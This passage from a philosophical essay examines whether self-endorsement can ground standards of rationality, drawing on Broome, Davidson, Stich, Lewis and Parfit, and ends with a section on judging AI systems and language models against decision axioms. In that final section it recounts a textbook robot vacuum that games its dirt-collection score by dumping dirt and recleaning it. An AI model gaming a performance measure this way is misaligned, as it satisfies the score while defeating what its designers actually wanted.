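These preferences go round in a circle, so they seem to violate transitivity. Maurice can answer that "home" is really two outcomes. Staying at home after turning down Rome (Hr) is pleasant, while staying at home after turning down mountaineering (Hm) is shameful. With R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences form a straight line:

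Hr > R > M > Hm

Philosophers *reindividuate* outcomes when they describe them more finely. As Filipović explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, people sometimes seem to violate even basic requirements such as transitivity in rational ways, and theorists reindividuate the outcomes to save the requirements from these counterexamples. The defence of Allais's choices does this by counting regret as part of the outcome.

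Broome worries that anyone could escape a charge of inconsistency by redescribing the outcomes. Alice, the victim of the money pump, prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to cherries, and cherries to an apple. She could say that an apple she chose over a banana is a different outcome from an apple she turned down for cherries, and likewise for the other fruits. Her three preferences would then involve six different outcomes. Transitivity applies only when two preferences have an outcome in common, so she could not violate it, and neither could anyone else.

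The alternative is to limit how finely people may describe outcomes. Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It may be rational to care about being a coward, in which case Maurice's preferences are consistent. It is presumably not rational to care whether a banana was available, so Alice's preferences are circular. But that conclusion depends on a judgement about what is worth caring about, which Alice may not share. People who follow Hume in accepting any coherent set of preferences therefore seem to have to either accept that nobody can violate transitivity or use an outside standard to say who has.

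A third option may be to let the agent decide which differences matter. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the Humean view against Broome, arguing that standard decision theory assumes the description of a decision problem already captures everything relevant to the agent. Maurice can say that turning down mountaineering would shame him and turning down Rome would not. Alice, in the money pump, can't say anything similar because she cares only about what she has at the end. By her own account, an apple is the same option in every choice, so her preferences conflict even if the critic adds no standard of his own.

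Broome replies that Maurice's defence requires him to prefer Hr to Hm, but nobody can offer him a choice between the two, since each includes having turned down a different offer. His choices therefore can't contradict his claim to have that preference.

This is less serious than it sounds, because preferences also affect what people hope for. Suppose a friend is about to phone Maurice to invite him either to Rome or to go mountaineering. If staying at home were the same to him in both cases, he should hope for mountaineering, which he prefers to staying at home. If he is telling the truth about his shame, he will hope for Rome, because he can then stay at home with a clear conscience.

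So testimony can give transitivity some content, especially when other people can check it, but only for people who admit that certain differences don't matter to them. A different Alice might sincerely care which other fruits had been on offer. Her preferences would be consistent, and anyone who called her irrational would have to argue that this is a silly thing to care about, much as they would with the man who ignores pain on Tuesdays.

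### Descriptions that change the experience

Gilboa and Schmeidler expected shoppers to feel foolish about letting the label on their beef sway them. But Keys and Schwartz (2007), in *"Leaky" Rationality*, cite a study in which beef labelled "75% lean" tasted better to people than beef labelled "25% fat". A shopper who chooses by the label may therefore enjoy her dinner more, which makes her choice look less foolish. Keys and Schwartz say that in cases like this, the way someone makes a decision "leaks" into how she experiences the result.

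They apply the same idea to the *sunk-cost fallacy*, the mistake of continuing with something because of money already spent. Suppose you are watching a boring film that is unlikely to improve. The standard advice is that whether you paid $7 or got in free should make no difference, because leaving won't bring the money back. But people who walk out of a film they paid for may feel they wasted the money, and the regret can spoil the rest of their evening. If so, leaving a film they paid for has a different result from leaving a free one.

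This leads back to Broome's dilemma. If any difference in experience makes two outcomes different, nobody ever commits the sunk-cost fallacy, because remembering a past cost changes how a person experiences the outcomes of their present choice.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested letting the people making the choices decide whether two problems are the same. He and Tversky counted a change of choice caused by a change of wording as a framing effect only if the person, on reflection, considered the two problems effectively identical. Keys and Schwartz found little published research that had asked people about this. One exception was a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch, who gave participants 15 pairs of problems, showing the two versions in each pair separately. She then showed them side by side and asked whether the difference between them justified treating them differently.

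In 14 of the 15 pairs of problems, most of the people who had shown the expected effect said that the two versions deserved different answers. Of the 67 people who would sit through the film only if they had paid, just 2 thought they should treat the two situations alike. The exception was a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will "save 200" for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone, but most prefer the gamble when the same programme is described as one in which "400 will die". Even here, only 21 of the 40 people whose choices had changed said that the two versions deserved the same answer.

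If we take these answers at face value, most of Frisch's participants were not irrational by their own standards. But her test was weaker than Gilboa's because she asked people whether a difference mattered without first explaining why it might not. Some of them might have changed their minds if they had heard the argument about the lost $7.

Another reason Keys and Schwartz distrust the answers is that people are often unaware of what affects their experience, so they may be wrong about which differences matter. In one experiment, people performed better after an energy drink that cost $1.89 than after the same drink at $0.89, which few of them would presumably have predicted. People also tend to favour reasons that sound businesslike. Many choose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a smaller one shaped like a heart, even when they expect to enjoy the heart more. Such people might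 endorse a formal rule about sunk costs and be worse off for following it.

Keys and Schwartz conclude that a theory of rationality has to consider what decisions are about and how they fit into someone's life. They describe a man so afraid of lifts that he always takes the stairs. Given his fear, each climb makes sense, but they think the rational thing is to get over the fear. Similarly, the film-goer would do better to learn not to regret leaving. They admit they don't have a complete theory of this kind. In *What Does It Mean To Be A Rational Decision Maker?* (2015), Schwartz later proposed judging decisions by whether they enable people to live good, meaningful and satisfying lives.

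What makes a life good may be an outside standard, depending on who decides it. A man who is afraid of lifts doesn't need an outside standard to criticise his fear, because he probably knows that lifts are safe and wishes he weren't afraid. A better example for Keys and Schwartz is a film-goer who hates waste and thinks that anyone who walks out *should* feel bad. To call her irrational, they would have to say that her regret is inappropriate, and she has not agreed to that.

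### Norms that nobody can lack

In the discussion so far, the agent decides which differences matter to her. Davidson argued that nobody has this kind of choice about certain basic norms of reasoning. In "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985, collected in *Problems of Rationality*, 2004), he asks whose standard a person must violate to be irrational.

Davidson's first answer sounds like the self-endorsement standard. Suppose a man finds his rake missing and believes, on slender evidence, that his neighbour stole it. Davidson says the man is not irrational if he considers the evidence sufficient. Even if he has much better evidence that his neighbour is innocent, he is irrational only if he recognises it as such and judges that it outweighs the rest. To be irrational, he seemingly must also accept the *requirement of total evidence*, the principle that people should believe whatever is best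 supported by all their evidence. Davidson thinks there is no real question of whether he accepts it, because we couldn't make sense of a person who did not generally reason in this way.

He adds an example from his own life. One warm afternoon he walked through an open door into what he took to be his house in Princeton. His neighbour's wife offered him a drink, which he thought was kind of her. Someone had moved the furniture and some of it was new, but his wife liked to rearrange things. Eventually he noticed that the room was a mirror image of his own and realised that he was next door. He had an explanation for each oddity, so he had never weighed the evidence and rejected it. But he did believe that people who need a series of strange explanations should consider other hypotheses, so he was inconsistent by his own best standards without being aware of it.

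Inconsistency is harder to show in a person who disputes the standard. Davidson imagines a tenant who can rent a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium-sized one for $800 or a small one for $600. She prefers the large house to the medium one and the medium one to the small one, because the extra cost is small each time. But she prefers the small house to the large one, because an extra $400 is too much. Offered all three, she takes the large one. When Davidson objects that she likes the small house better, she replies that she does only if the medium one isn't available.

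Davidson admits that he might have trouble explaining why this is irrational. Ahmed's test would catch her, since her choices follow the same pattern as C4, but she would have to care what she would have chosen from the full list. Davidson says instead that he should never have tried to make her accept the principles of decision theory, because she already has them. His argument runs roughly like this:

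1. A belief is the belief it is partly because of what causes it and partly because of its connections with the person's other beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. It cannot lose most of these connections and remain the same belief. If someone wanted to stay dry but had no tendency to take an umbrella or do anything else about the rain, we would have little reason to say she believed that it was about to rain.
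3. So anyone who has beliefs at all must be largely consistent in thought and action.
4. When such a person violates a basic norm, she therefore departs from a norm of her own.

When someone accused Davidson's father of contradicting himself, he would sometimes reply, "I'll contradict myself if I want to." Davidson thought this could not be his father's general policy. People understood the reply only because most of what his father said and did was consistent.

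These norms are internal in one respect, since every thinker already follows them most of the time. Davidson says that at this level the standards of the agent and the critic merge. But the norms don't depend on what the agent thinks of them. Davidson holds that people can't decide whether to accept them, because anyone who can decide anything already has them. If the norms are binding, they bind even people who say they reject them, so in this respect they count as a fixed standard.

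It is less clear that Davidson's argument shows the norms of consistency are binding. At most, the first three steps show that people must usually be consistent, which is not a reason to be consistent on any particular occasion. A man who usually walks to work doesn't make a mistake when he takes the bus. Davidson describes a lapse as a departure from a person's "usual and best modes of thought", but his argument shows only that consistency is usual, not that it is best. He could reply that belief differs from walking because believing something involves treating what contradicts it as false. That is plausible for flat contradictions, but a person who breaks the norm once and doesn't mind can still ask what is wrong with an exception.

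The argument also works better for some norms than for others. We have no trouble understanding the tenant, or people who choose A and D in the Allais problem. Davidson says there is no definite list of basic norms, and that the more irrational someone is, the less clear it becomes what any of her attitudes are. That is a good reason to think everyone must be fairly consistent, but not that everyone must satisfy transitivity or independence in particular. The argument also doesn't clearly apply to Victor, who denies that the base rate is evidence about his own case. By Davidson's reasoning about the rake, Victor could be irrational to ignore the base rate only if he recognised it as evidence.

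Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, raises a different objection to Davidson's principle of charity, which requires interpreters to find other people largely rational. Gibson argues that a mind could contain modules too irrational to fit the principle. Davidson could answer that it applies to whole people, especially since he already divides the mind into parts to explain irrationality. But he also says that each part has its own structure of beliefs and desires, so he would need to explain how irrational a part can be before it no longer has beliefs and desires at all.

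Asking people whether they accept norms of consistency would not settle whether they follow them. If a woman says she rejects consistency, we can understand her only by assuming that her words are consistent with each other and with the rest of what she does. Her statement is good evidence of her opinion of the norm, but much weaker evidence that she doesn't follow it.

### Many goals for the same behaviour

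Interpreters who follow Davidson assume that people are largely rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows what happens without this assumption when a machine tries to work out, by watching people, both what they want and what mistakes they make in pursuing it.

They call a complete account of what a person would do in every situation her *policy*, π. A *reward function*, R, scores each action in each situation by how well it serves her goals. A *planner*, p, is the procedure that turns goals into behaviour, with all its biases. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if

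p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their first theorem that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is short because one possible planner produces the policy whatever the reward function is.

Suppose a woman takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. At least four explanations fit her behavior.

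| Her goal | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To stay dry without carrying an umbrella she doesn't need | She does what serves the goal best |
| The exact reverse | She does what serves the goal worst |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | She does what serves the goal best |
| None | She follows fixed habits that ignore her goals |

Further observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. The second explanation reverses both the goal and the procedure. Let −p be the planner that treats any goal as p would treat its opposite. Then

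−p(−R) = p(R) = π

and the two reversals cancel out. But they completely change how rational she looks. According to the first explanation she never makes a mistake, and according to the second she does nothing else.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, does not rule out the last three explanations, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goals. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The third and fourth contain hardly anything else, so they are among the simplest possible. The second is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs.

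With real people, the explanation most of us would accept is probably more complicated than these. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases would have to include the size of every such effect. The explanation by fixed habits can leave out these sizes because it doesn't treat any of the effects as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last part of their case but do not prove it. Their results also require a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which a favourite explanation had the shortest program.

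So observers cannot establish that a person is irrational just by combining her behaviour with a preference for simple explanations. They also need assumptions about what goals people are likely to have and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

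Under Davidson's principle of charity, observers assume that people are mostly rational. So they can't interpret a woman as always acting against her own goal, but they can still interpret her goal as doing exactly what she does, in which case she could never make a mistake. To find any mistakes, observers also have to assume that people want certain kinds of things. This is a problem for the self-endorsement standard, which is supposed to leave people's goals up to them.

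The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares accounts of a person's goals with theories in physics. Two physical theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction. Two accounts of someone's goals can also agree about everything she will do, but the difference between them still matters to anyone who wants to help her. On a wet day, a friend who accepted the first account would offer the woman an umbrella, while a friend who accepted the second would hide it.

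The friend can't settle the matter just by asking her what she wants, because talking is also behaviour, and all four explanations can account for her answer. Someone who always acted against her own goals might want to get wet but say she wanted to stay dry, because people would then lend her umbrellas. Her answer helps only if we assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann also caution that people's reports of their own values vary with the order of the questions, and that people are bad at noticing their own biases.

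It might help to look at how the person reaches her decisions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a woman playing poker against a man called Bob. She has a full house, kings and tens, and can lose only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She stays in. She may trust the odds and want to win money. Or she may trust Bob's confidence and want him to win, because she is attracted to him and hopes to flatter him. If we could see that she calculates the odds from the cards and stays in when she is likely to win, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would have to know which parts of her thinking represented the cards and winning, and that also requires interpretation.

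All this limits what other people can prove about the woman with the umbrella, but she may still have goals of her own. In practice we assume that people usually try to get what they want and usually say what it is, and this lets us judge her by her own goals. These assumptions are much more modest than a rule that everyone must satisfy the independence axiom. They are least reliable for people who want unusual things. Anyone who saw a man choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday would probably think he had confused the days, and would need a lot of explanation from him before believing he had chosen what he wanted.

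## Whether endorsement can justify the standards themselves

Anyone who criticises another person's reasoning relies on some rule, and that rule may be wrong. The critic can defend it by appealing to a more basic rule, but someone can then ask what justifies that one. Some philosophers have hoped that endorsement could end these questions. One proposal is that a rule is correct if people still accept it after comparing it with the inferences they actually make. A less ambitious proposal is that a rule for forming beliefs must at least come out best when someone uses it to compare it with other rules.

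### How rules and inferences justify each other

David Hume asked what justifies the belief that bread will go on nourishing us because it always has. We can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf will be poisonous. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman replied that nobody can guarantee a prediction, so justifying one must mean something other than guaranteeing it. He suggested looking at how people justify the rules of logic.

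According to Goodman, people justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and they justify the rule by showing that it agrees with the inferences they make and accept. They change a rule if it leads to an inference they won't accept, and drop an inference if it breaks a rule they won't change.

Suppose a man believes that whatever has always happened will keep happening. He has woken up every morning of his life, so by this rule he will never die. He rejects that conclusion and narrows the rule. Later he meets two people from Leeds who play chess and concludes that most people in Leeds play. But he thinks two people are too few to judge a city by, and he would not give up that rule, so he drops the conclusion about Leeds.

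Goodman admitted that this looks circular but called the circle virtuous. He thought agreement between rules and inferences was the only justification either needed. John Rawls, who applied the same method to morality, named this agreement *reflective equilibrium*.

Goodman's account does not determine whether to change the rule or the judgement when they conflict. Savage kept the sure-thing principle and changed his choice, while Allais kept his choices and rejected the principle. Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, interpret Goodman as holding that many ways of settling such a conflict are equally acceptable. If so, Savage and Allais could both be justified.

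Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, points out that Goodman could have meant either that equilibrium is what justification consists in or that it is merely good evidence that a rule is justified. If it is only evidence, people can reach equilibrium on a rule that isn't justified. Stich thinks Goodman probably meant the first, stronger claim, and endorsement can be the source of a rule's authority only if that claim is true.

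### Why experiments might be unable to show incompetence

Cohen (2012), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, a reprint of a paper from 1981, used a similar account of justification to defend ordinary people against psychologists. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The evidence for a theory of how people ought to reason is people's intuitions about particular inferences, meaning their immediate and untutored inclinations to judge them good or bad.
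2. The best theory is the simplest set of rules that fits most of these intuitions.
3. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason must also find the simplest set of rules that fits most of the same intuitions.
4. So the two theories are identical, and people's underlying ability cannot fall short of how they ought to reason.

Cohen accepted that people make mistakes. He relied on a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, the rules a speaker has mastered, and *performance*, what the speaker says. A tired or distracted person may say something ungrammatical without having forgotten any grammar. Cohen thought that experiments could likewise reveal lapses in how people use their ability to reason, but not a defect in the ability itself.

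One of Stich's examples shows how much this distinction has to explain. The psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four cards, each with one half masked. The visible halves were a left half with a circle, a left half without one, a right half with a circle and a right half without one. People were asked which masks they would need to remove to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The answer is the masks on the first and last cards, since only these cards could have a circle on the left and none on the right. In one group of 128 university students, 5 got it right.

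Some people who had chosen only the first card then unmasked the last card too and found a circle on its left. Many of them agreed that this card broke the rule but still insisted that they had not needed to see it. This is unlike a slip of the tongue, which speakers usually recognise when they hear it repeated.

Cohen's side can cite another version of the experiment, in which the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp. In one test of this kind, 22 of 24 people chose correctly. They could evidently apply such a rule in a familiar setting, so perhaps the abstract cards kept people from using an ability they had. But the result is also compatible with a more limited ability that covers everyday rules like the one about stamps and not rules about circles.

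Stich's main objection is that Cohen assumes everyone has the same competence. French and Korean speakers have mastered different grammars, and people might have mastered different rules of reasoning too. Nobody needs to decide which language is correct, but if people's rules of reasoning differ, Cohen has to say which rules are correct.

Cohen could say that each person's rules are correct for that person, but then no inference would be bad if it fitted the reasoner's own competence. He could instead follow the majority, but there may not be one, and if most people reason badly about statistics, their bad reasoning would become the standard. He briefly suggested that the competence may be innate, which might explain why everyone would share it. But whether everyone does share it is an empirical question, so his argument would then depend on the kind of psychological research it was meant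 to overrule.

### Bad rules that might survive reflection

Stich and Nisbett looked for rules that are plainly wrong but that people would still accept after comparing them with their own inferences. Their best-known example is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that in a fair game of chance, an outcome becomes more likely the longer it fails to appear. They quote Henry Coppée, whose *Elements of Logic* (1874) told readers that if a face of a die has not come up in very many throws, its chances grow until they are close to certainty. Coppée's rule agreed with his inferences. (He was a professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania when his book first appeared, and Goodman later held the same post.)

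Another example concerns medical treatment. In experiments by Smedslund and by Ward and Jenkins, people saw figures like these:

| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Not treated | 287 | 41 |

The recovery rate was 87.5% for both treated and untreated patients, but many people concluded that the treatment worked, citing the 581 treated patients who had been cured. They were also prepared to endorse the rule behind this mistake, that if one thing often follows another, the earlier thing makes the later one more likely.

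Stich and Nisbett also describe a good rule that many people do not accept. Suppose both parents in a family are taller than 94% of people of their sex. The children of such couples tend to be closer to average height, an effect statisticians call *regression to the mean*. It occurs because the two generations' heights are imperfectly correlated, so part of what made the parents exceptional does not carry over. Most people expect the children to be equally tall on average, and when researchers asked people to explain predictions of this sort, the rules they gave left regression out. Stich and Nisbett conclude that reflective equilibrium is neither sufficient nor necessary for a rule to be justified.

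Stich and Nisbett concede that they have better evidence about which inferences people make than about which rules people would endorse. A defender of Goodman can therefore reply that the gambler has not yet reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agree that teaching often works. When they ask the gambler whether past throws affect future ones, he says no, and he usually can't explain how a long run without a six could then make a six more likely.

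But they found that teaching could also work in the other direction. They told a few people that a fair coin must produce roughly equal numbers of heads and tails in the long run, so a run of heads must be followed by extra tails. Some began to wonder whether they had been right to reject the gambler's fallacy. The researchers stopped "for obvious moral reasons" before anyone accepted the fallacy.

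The argument they used is mistaken, because the proportion of heads approaches half without any extra tails. If a fair coin lands heads 10 times in a row and is then tossed 1,000 more times, we should expect 510 heads in 1,010 tosses, or 50.5%. A patient teacher could explain this, so Stich and Nisbett have not shown that people would keep the fallacy after hearing everything relevant. An unfinished conversation with a few people also doesn't show that false rules are as easy to teach as true ones. But a defender of Goodman who counts only sound arguments is using an outside standard, as in the case of the roulette player.

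In his 1988 paper, Stich argues that the objection doesn't depend on how many such people exist. If justification consists in reflective equilibrium, then anyone who could reach equilibrium with the gambler's fallacy would be justified in using it. Someone surely could, even if nobody ever has. Some philosophers accept that the rule would be justified for that person. Stich says he has heard people defend this position in conversation but has never seen it in print.

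The position is more plausible as a claim about the gambler than about his rule. If he has thought as hard as he can and sees no mistake, he would pass Gilboa and Schmeidler's regret test. But he will still lose money if he pays extra to bet on numbers that are "due", and his being content with the rule doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt it.

### Experts and wider reflection

Stich and Nisbett consider repairing Goodman's account by changing whose reflection counts. On this proposal, a rule is justified if it is in reflective equilibrium for the experts on that kind of inference. The proposal gives the right answers about the gambler's fallacy and regression to the mean, since today's statisticians reject the first and accept the second. It also fits the behavior of educated people, who defer to experts about medicine, paintings and mathematical proofs.

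They nevertheless reject the proposal because of people they call cognitive rebels, who say that a rule is justified even though the experts reject it. If "justified" meant "accepted by the experts on reflection", a rebel would be contradicting himself. He may be foolish, but he is disagreeing with the experts rather than misusing a word. Experts can also be wrong. Coppée was a professor who wrote a logic textbook, and a gambler in 1874 could have cited him as an authority. If only people who reason well count as experts, we need to know what good reasoning is before we can identify them.

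Stich and Nisbett suggest instead that someone who calls a rule justified means that it agrees with the reflective practice of whichever people *she* thinks appropriate. The rebel can then appeal to himself without contradiction. They accept that some disputes about whose judgement counts could not be resolved rationally, and compare these to political disputes, which people settle through social power, personal style and historical accident. This may be how some intellectual disputes end, but Victor's disagreement with his doctor is also about his health, and the count of 5,095 people would still bear on that if every statistician lost their influence.

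Another repair is *wide reflective equilibrium*, which requires a person's rules to agree not only with her inferences but also with her beliefs about other subjects, such as knowledge, meaning and psychology. This helps with ordinary gamblers, who usually believe that dice cannot keep track of earlier throws, but not with a gambler who believes that fate evens out everyone's luck, because his rule fits his view of the world very well. Stich suspects that wider reflection may even let in more bad rules, because many people are deeply attached to outlandish philosophical views. It is also hard to know what anyone would accept after working out all her opinions on such subjects.

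Stich eventually decided that these repairs addressed the wrong problem. Suppose philosophers perfectly defined what English speakers mean by "justified", and our reasoning met that definition. Another culture might reason differently and have its own word for approving of inferences, and its reasoning might meet that standard equally well. Knowing this would not help anyone choose between the two ways of reasoning. Stich thinks we can instead judge them by how well they lead to other things people value, such as happiness, the power to predict and control nature, or true beliefs.

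### Methods that rate themselves best

If what matters is true belief, we can use a method of reasoning to estimate its own accuracy. David Lewis did this in his 1971 paper *Immodest Inductive Methods*. An *inductive method* is a rule that assigns credences to hypotheses based on evidence. Some hypotheses are about how accurate various methods will be, so a person can use her method to estimate the accuracy of every method, including her own. Lewis called a method *immodest* if, by its own estimates, no other method is more accurate.

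Lewis argued that a person who wants accuracy can go on trusting a method only if it is immodest, meaning that it doesn't imply that some other method is more accurate. If her method does imply this, she should switch to the other method, and if that one implies that a third is more accurate, she should switch again. Lewis compared a method that isn't immodest to a consumer magazine that advises its readers to buy a rival magazine instead.

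The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same evidence. A woman who forecasts rain by looking at the clouds may expect the weather service to do better, but only because it has satellites. Her method should lead her to adopt the official forecast once she hears it. Her method would be flawed only if it implied that a different figure she could work out from what she already knew was likely to be more accurate than her own.

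Lewis's requirement is very easy to meet if we measure accuracy with the Brier score. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain, and count only the penalty for that one statement. If it rains, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. If it doesn't, the penalty is 0.7², or 0.49. Weighting these by her own credences, she expects a penalty of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

She expects a penalty of 0.25 for a credence of 0.5, because that is the penalty whether or not it rains. So by her own estimate, 0.7 is better. But people with other credences can say the same of theirs.

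| Credence used to make the estimate | Expected penalty for 0.2 | Expected penalty for 0.5 | Expected penalty for 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

In every row, the lowest penalty belongs to the credence that the person already has. A little algebra shows why. If her credence is p, the penalty she expects for any credence c is

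p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The first part of the result doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only when c equals p. So everyone expects their own credence to do best, whatever evidence they have and however badly they have used it. (Accuracy dominance is different, because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the chance of rain.)

The people who are most sure of themselves expect the smallest penalties. The graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world expects a penalty of zero. Victor, whose credence that he is ill is 0.95, expects a penalty of about 0.05 for his own answer and 0.91 for an answer of 2%.

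Lewis's requirement applies to methods, though, and Victor's method might fail it if he assessed the method across a whole group. By figures he already accepts, 2% is a far more accurate answer than 95% across everyone who tests positive. His method passes only because he assesses it one person at a time and disregards its record across the group.

Some methods pass by their own standards even when their record counts. A man who always expected the future to be unlike the past would have been wrong about bread, sunrise and everything else every day of his life. By his own rule, this failure would be an excellent reason to expect success tomorrow. Hume's problem arises because people who expect the future to resemble the past also use their own rule to defend it. Their record is much better, but the man can discount it without contradicting himself.

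### Advice to abandon a theory

Theories of choice can fail to recommend themselves in a different way. *Rational choice* describes a case adapted from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. A woman may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in one box and left the other empty. If he predicted that she would take A, he put the $100 in B, and if he predicted B, he put it in A. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he tossed a coin to choose the box.

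Causal decision theory always recommends taking a box. The money is already in place, so her choice can't move it. If x is her credence that it is in A, then A is worth $100x to her and B is worth $100(1 − x). Whatever x is, at least one box is worth $50 or more, which beats the $40 in the envelope. Leaning towards either box gives her evidence that the money is in the other, which changes x but still leaves one box worth more than the envelope.

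Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. People who take a box then get about $10 on average, while people who take the envelope get $40. Now suppose that the day before, when the predictor has not yet made his prediction, someone offers to commit the woman to taking the envelope. She knows that if she stays free, she will take a box and the predictor will probably have foreseen which one, so she expects only about $10. Causal decision theory therefore recommends accepting the offer, even though it recommends against the envelope in a direct choice among the three options.

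Ahmed thinks this counts against causal decision theory, because its followers fail his stability test, though he adds that the uncertainty about the boxes may matter. A defender can also say that the two pieces of advice concern different choices. On the first day, the woman can avoid a contest with someone who will probably outguess her. On the second, the contest is over, and she can only choose among two boxes and an envelope whose contents are fixed. James Joyce has defended taking a box in a similar case.

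In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit gives a more general reason not to reject a theory merely because it implies that people should not follow it. He discusses the theory that each person should do whatever makes her own life go best. In his example, Kate is a writer who cares more than anything about making her books as good as possible. She often works so hard that she becomes exhausted and depressed, and on those occasions working less would be better for her. But if she cared less about her books, she would find her work boring and be less happy overall. The theory therefore implies that she should keep her strong desire, even though it sometimes leads her to act against the theory.

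In another of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational for a short time. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It was therefore rational for the man to take the drug.

Parfit argues that a theory of rationality could be true even if it implied that everyone should stop believing it. He imagines that Satan knows which theory is correct and makes anyone who believes it suffer. By the theory's own standards, people would do better to believe something else. But Satan would have changed only the effects of believing the theory, not whether it was correct.

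Parfit's reply is a good one to anyone who thinks the envelope refutes causal decision theory outright, because the theory ranks acts by their effects and binding oneself has good effects. But the reply does not show that the theory is right about the boxes. A woman who follows the theory, wants money and repeatedly gets an empty box may still reasonably ask why she should keep following advice that she would pay to escape.

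Parfit's reply doesn't work against Lewis, because Lewis is concerned with the accuracy of a method's answers, not the effects of using it. A woman's method might give 0.7 as the best estimate of the chance of rain and also imply that she would be happier if she stopped thinking about rain. She can accept both. But if the method gave 0.7 and also implied that 0.6 was more accurate on the same evidence, she would not know which figure to believe.

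### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Endorsing a rule does not make it correct, since a gambler can endorse the gambler's fallacy. A rule can also be correct without anyone endorsing it. Children of very tall parents would still tend to be closer to average height than their parents, even if nobody could be persuaded to expect it. A rule can even recommend its own use and still be wrong, as happens with the method of someone who expects the future to be unlike the past. If Parfit is right, a correct theory of choice need not always recommend its own use.

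Lewis's requirement is the best candidate for a necessary condition. Suppose a method implies that a rival is more accurate on the same evidence. If that is true, the rival is better, and if it is false, the method has produced at least one false estimate. In either case, someone who aims at accuracy cannot fully rely on the method. This does not quite prove that the method is defective, because a reasonable estimate can turn out to be false.

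Critics of a rule still have to start from something they accept, and reflective equilibrium has a more modest use as evidence. Someone could show Coppée the results of 10,000 throws of a fair die and ask him to look at what followed each long run without a six. He would find that the next throw was a six about one time in six, as it was after any other throws. He would have to trust the record and let it guide his expectations, but he presumably already treated other records that way in the rest of his life. The argument would rely on rules he accepted, but the results of the throws would be what supported its conclusion.

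Nobody can keep a similar record for the independence axiom. We could watch people play Allais's lotteries 10,000 times and learn how often each option paid, but everyone in the dispute already knows the odds. The evidence about independence therefore depends more on what people accept after reflection than the evidence about dice does, so the fact that Savage and Allais never agreed matters more than a similar disagreement about dice would.

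## Judging AI systems irrational

Savage and Allais could disagree about the right choice partly because nobody had written down what a person's choices are supposed to achieve. The people who build an AI system often write this down. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call it a *performance measure*, a rule that scores what happens as the system acts. They call an agent rational if it always picks the action with the highest expected score, given what it has observed and the knowledge it started with.

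This definition allows for bad luck, and it applies whether or not the system accepts the measure. But it leaves the choice of measure to the designer. In one of the textbook's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner scores points for the amount of dirt it picks up. It can score highly by cleaning the floor, tipping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. By the definition, a robot that does this is rational. The designer made the mistake, and should have given points for a clean floor.

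Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, call this a *deflationary* sense of "rational", in which a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, by whatever means. They contrast it with a *representational* sense, which concerns whether the system's beliefs and other inner states are properly related to each other and to its behaviour. A vacuum cleaner can be rational in the deflationary sense without believing anything. The self-endorsement standard needs the representational sense, because a system with no beliefs or judgements has nothing to endorse.

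Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no single obvious performance measure. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then train it further to give answers that people rate as helpful, truthful or concise. These aims can conflict. Researchers have therefore often tested whether language models choose rationally by checking their choices against the axioms of decision theory.

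### Language models and the axioms of choice

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models complied more often in "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Some tasks gave the model an explicit goal. A model told to make as much money as possible can satisfy the independence axiom just by calculating averages correctly, so its compliance is weak evidence that it has orderly preferences of its own. But thinking models also tended to maximise expected winnings without being told to.

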